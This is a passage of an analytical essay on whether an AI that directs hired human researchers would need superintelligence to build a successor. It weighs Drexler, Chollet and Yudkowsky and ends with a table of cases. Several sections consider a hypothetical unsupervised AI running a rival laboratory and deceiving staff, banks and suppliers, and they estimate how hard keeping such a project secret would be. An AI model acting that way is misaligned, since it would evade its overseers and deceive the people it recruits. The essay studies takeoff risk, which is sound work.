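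Slowing company growth is weak evidence about this, because revenue can level off when a company runs out of new customers, even if its products keep getting better. But Intel did improve its own tools for decades without an explosion. Its engineers had to learn their trade one at a time, and it couldn't copy the best of them.

A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* thinks corporations are a poor comparison for AI because employees' incentives often conflict, especially as a corporation grows and adds levels of management, and because employees can usually stop it from doing anything too objectionable. These are good reasons to expect an AI that works alone to behave differently from Intel. But an AI that depends on hired people would face both problems, and the more human labour it used, the more its prospects would resemble those of an ordinary company.

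### Persuading people to take part

Thousands of people already build frontier AI willingly, for pay, so a system would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to get skilled people to build something that might endanger them. It would only have to offer them a better job than the one they have.

This reply is weaker if the employer is an AI acting on its own. Someone who works for an AI company knows which people are in charge and can take a concern to them, or to a regulator. The same person might refuse to work for an unsupervised AI at any salary. The system would then have to find people who didn't mind, or hide what it was.

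Keeping the project secret becomes very difficult as it grows. If each worker has a 1% chance every month of discovering the truth and telling someone, a project with ten workers has about a 30% chance of staying secret for a year. With 100 workers, the chance is about six in a million. To have an even chance of keeping a project with 1,000 workers secret for a year, the system would have to reduce each worker's monthly chance of exposing it to about one in 17,000.

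The 1% figure is invented, and real workers would talk to one another, so their chances wouldn't be independent. The system could reduce the risk by giving people small tasks with no obvious purpose, but this wouldn't work for a research team. Deceiving a whole laboratory for long enough to build a frontier model might take superhuman skill, so the objection has some force in that case, but it doesn't apply to a project that people join knowingly.

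### Knowing how to build a superintelligence

It seems that a system could tell people how to build a superintelligence only if it knew how to build one itself. An objector might argue that a system with this knowledge would already be a superintelligence, or would at least have nothing left to discover.

The argument confuses having a complete design with having a way to find the next improvement. AI companies work without a complete design for a superintelligence, by trying changes to their present models, testing the results and keeping what works. Fodor expects a superintelligence to consist of many specialised parts, and thinks making them work together would take a great deal of trial and error. He uses this to argue against a takeoff within days, but it is also a good reply to the argument from knowledge, because people who work by trial and error don't need to know the answer in advance.

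Builders also don't need to have the ability they are trying to build. The people who made AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, couldn't play nearly as well as it did. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* gives an example of the reverse, a machine that reasons well enough to pass IQ tests but is useless at building better AIs.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler notes that we call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. The standard definitions of superintelligence combine these two senses, which makes the distinction easy to miss. AI developers routinely separate learning from ability when they use a learning algorithm to produce a finished system that no longer contains the algorithm. A project can therefore be good at producing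 ability without having much of that ability itself.

Small steps may make the task easier as well. The writer Ted Chiang has questioned whether a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. In the blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, cowtrix answers that going from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that 50 such steps would reach 350.

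This is correct but incomplete, because the steps may get harder. If each took 5% more work than the last, the fiftieth would take about 11 times as much work as the first, and all 50 together would take about 209 times as much, rather than 50 times. The reply also depends on each step leaving the system better placed to take the next, which may not happen if the improvement is in an unrelated skill.

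Small improvements are also harder to recognise. If two models each answer a separate random set of 1,000 questions and get about half of them right, their scores will typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points through chance alone, so a real one-point improvement would easily go unnoticed. Each model would have to answer 20,000 questions for a one-point gain to be twice the typical chance difference. Giving both models the same questions would help, but a project that takes many small steps still needs good tests and enough compute to run them.

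Recognising small improvements takes care and money, but people already do it, so it doesn't require a superintelligence. An AI system can still fail at it, as the research agents that wrote confident papers about weak results did. Such a system would make little progress because its judgement would be worse than a good human researcher's.

### Research automation without a single agent

Drexler also describes how AI could speed up AI research without any one system in charge. He argues that research is made up of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires competence at everything. Separate AI services could take over these tasks one by one, and a better service for one task would help people and other services with the rest. As AI did more of the work, each improvement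 would lead to the next more quickly.

The ability to build better AI would then belong to the research process as a whole, not to any one participant. Drexler thinks that a single agent that transformed itself would be harder to build and would add nothing useful. The process might later produce such agents, but it wouldn't need them to get started. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 are mistaken, because people and AI services could together reach superintelligent performance before any single system outperformed an organisation.

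Drexler's account depends on the tasks in AI research being only loosely connected. He regards it as fairly uncontroversial that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can eventually take over all the tasks in AI research. But someone also has to decide which tasks to do next and how to interpret conflicting results from two services. A company could automate every task on Drexler's list and still have to wait for its senior researchers to make those decisions.

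Drexler expects people to guide the development of new AI applications, and thinks that asking for their advice will often be economical. He expects basic research to need much less guidance. His model therefore answers the claim of circularity well, but gives little support to the idea of AI directing human labour, because in it people mostly set the aims and AI services do the work.

### Only one more laboratory

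An objector could drop the claim of circularity and still argue that the system wouldn't matter much. A human-level system with hired staff would be only one more laboratory, and several existing laboratories already have thousands of employees and spend billions of dollars a year. Those laboratories might build the same successor at about the same time without the system's help. Salib notes that people might create a dangerous superintelligence with no help from AI at all.

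*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an online essay written when AI could do little more than complete lines of code, makes a similar argument about programmers. If a shortage of junior programmers had been holding back progress, AI companies would presumably have hired more of them, so an AI that could do only a junior programmer's work shouldn't change much. The same goes for an AI manager no better than the managers these companies could hire.

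Some of the new laboratory's staff would have worked on AI anyway. Suppose a system hires 100 engineers, 70 of whom would otherwise have done equally useful work at other AI companies. If they are as productive under the system as they would have been elsewhere, it adds the work of 30 engineers. If it makes them 10% more productive, it adds the work of 40. If it makes them 30% less productive, it adds nothing overall, although the project may still produce a good model.

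This is the best argument against the importance of AI-directed human labour, and it doesn't depend on any confusion about superintelligence. But it assumes that a human-level system is equivalent to one more person. AI systems can work faster than people, may cost much less, and can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Hertling (2014) emphasises these differences in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, a reply to Naam. A person can type about 50 words a minute, whereas an AI could communicate with tens of thousands of computers at once, and Hertling writes that even a modest AI could reproduce millions of times in a day.

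Low cost is a direct answer to the point about junior programmers. A company that wouldn't pay 10,000 more people to write code might run 10,000 copies of a model for a small fraction of the price, if it had spare hardware.

Cheap copies also give a laboratory an advantage only if its rivals can't use them. If a system runs on a commercial or open-weight model, every other laboratory can run the same model, usually on more hardware, so a single project of this kind would probably contribute very little.

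Such systems could still speed up the whole field if every laboratory used them, even though removing any one AI-directed project might change nothing. The main exception is a leading company that keeps its best model to itself. Its rivals can't copy the advantage straight away, so one system there could on its own make a noticeable difference.

### Whether one system could outdo a civilisation

In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argues that no individual person could build an AI more capable than themselves, and that no individual AI could either. He attributes the ability to build AI to civilisation as a whole, and says that developing it took billions of people thousands of years, with the help of books, mathematics and computers.

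Yudkowsky answers the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that Chollet needs a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than human civilisation has. He offers Go as a counterexample. People had built up a large body of knowledge about the game over centuries, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks why building AI would be different.

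One difference is that a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each one at almost no cost. Many experiments in AI research are expensive, and their results can be ambiguous. Vinding adds that the speed of such programs is misleading. AlphaZero, a later program in the same line, mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in less than a day each, but it relied on hardware that took decades to develop and an algorithm that many people had refined over years.

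Another of Yudkowsky's examples bears more directly on human labour. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat thousands of people in a single game. They coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people often combine their abilities very inefficiently, so a mind doesn't need a thousand times the power of a human brain to beat a thousand brains.

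However, a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while a laboratory can run hundreds of experiments at once. And if people do pool their abilities poorly, a system that relies on hired staff will have the same problem. The Kasparov game is therefore better evidence of what a very capable system might do alone than of what it might do with a large workforce.

Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether human thinking limits AI research at all. Chollet thinks that our brains have never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. He expects that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. If each tenfold increase in thinking speed multiplied progress by the same factor, his first guess would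 imply that researchers who thought ten times as fast would make about 3.7 times the progress.

Vinding is more pessimistic. He thinks that if a million times as many agents were writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the limits, and that improving those would mean improving much of the world economy. None of these figures was measured, but even Yudkowsky expects most of a thousandfold gain in speed to be wasted.

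A system that thinks faster than people would waste more of its speed if it directed them, because its staff would still think at the ordinary speed. It therefore has a strong reason to do the work itself wherever it can, and to hire people only for what it does badly or can't do at all.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less about circularity than they appear to. Chollet expects future AIs to contribute to civilisation, and civilisation to use them to build better ones, though he denies that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. A system with hired staff also doesn't have to outdo civilisation alone, because its engineers bring part of civilisation with them, including their training, their colleagues' advice and years of published research.

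### Where the objection holds

This argument is weakest when an AI joins an existing laboratory, because the people there supply whatever it lacks. Even leading a laboratory would require only the judgement and management skills of the people who do it now.

An AI system that ran a rival laboratory openly would also have to raise money, sign contracts through some legal entity and win the trust of staff and suppliers. Human founders have done all of this without superhuman abilities. An AI might find it harder because investors and regulators would distrust it, but being cleverer wouldn't necessarily help with that. The objection that it would be only one more laboratory is strongest in this case.

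Whether this would take a superintelligence depends on the size of the project and whether it must be kept secret. A system could conceivably fine-tune an open-weight model in secret with one or two freelancers. If it were building a frontier model, the companies selling it the hardware would want to know who their customer was.

Outpacing the whole industry within months is the hardest case. A project with a tenth of the industry's staff and compute would have to get nine times as much out of each person and chip as its rivals just to match their combined output. A project inside a leading company could start with a smaller disadvantage, but management close to human level would still not be enough.

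It would also run into delays that better management can't remove. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, emphasises the *generation time*, which is how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes to get from one AI to a better one. If each generation takes four months, a tenfold gain in a year would require each of the three generations to be about 2.2 times as capable as the last. If each takes two weeks, 26 improvements of about 9% would be enough. The paper also finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives time lags as a reason not to expect an extremely sudden shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress.

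Human labour lengthens a generation, so it fits especially badly with the speed Yudkowsky expected in 2008. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes him as expecting a local jump in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hiring and training a research team can easily take longer than that.

So a system would probably have to be a superintelligence, measured against whole organisations, to outpace everyone else in a few months with hired staff. Even then, the full history needn't be circular, because that system could be the latest in a line of successors, the earliest of which only helped at a laboratory that people ran.

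| Case | Ability the system needs | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting a laboratory | Competence at some research or engineering tasks, with people to choose the aims and check the results | No |
| Leading a laboratory | Research judgement and management about as good as those of its present leaders | No, but the system adds little unless it is better or much cheaper than they are |
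| Running a rival openly | The same, plus the ability to raise billions of dollars, sign contracts through a legal entity and win people's trust | No, but it may be only one more laboratory |
| Running a rival in secret | The same, plus the ability to deceive staff, banks and suppliers for months or years | Probably at the frontier, but not for a small project that adapts an existing model |
| Outpacing the whole industry within months | Far better use of people and compute than all rivals combined, and a way around slow experiments and construction | Yes, for that system, though less capable systems could have helped to build it |
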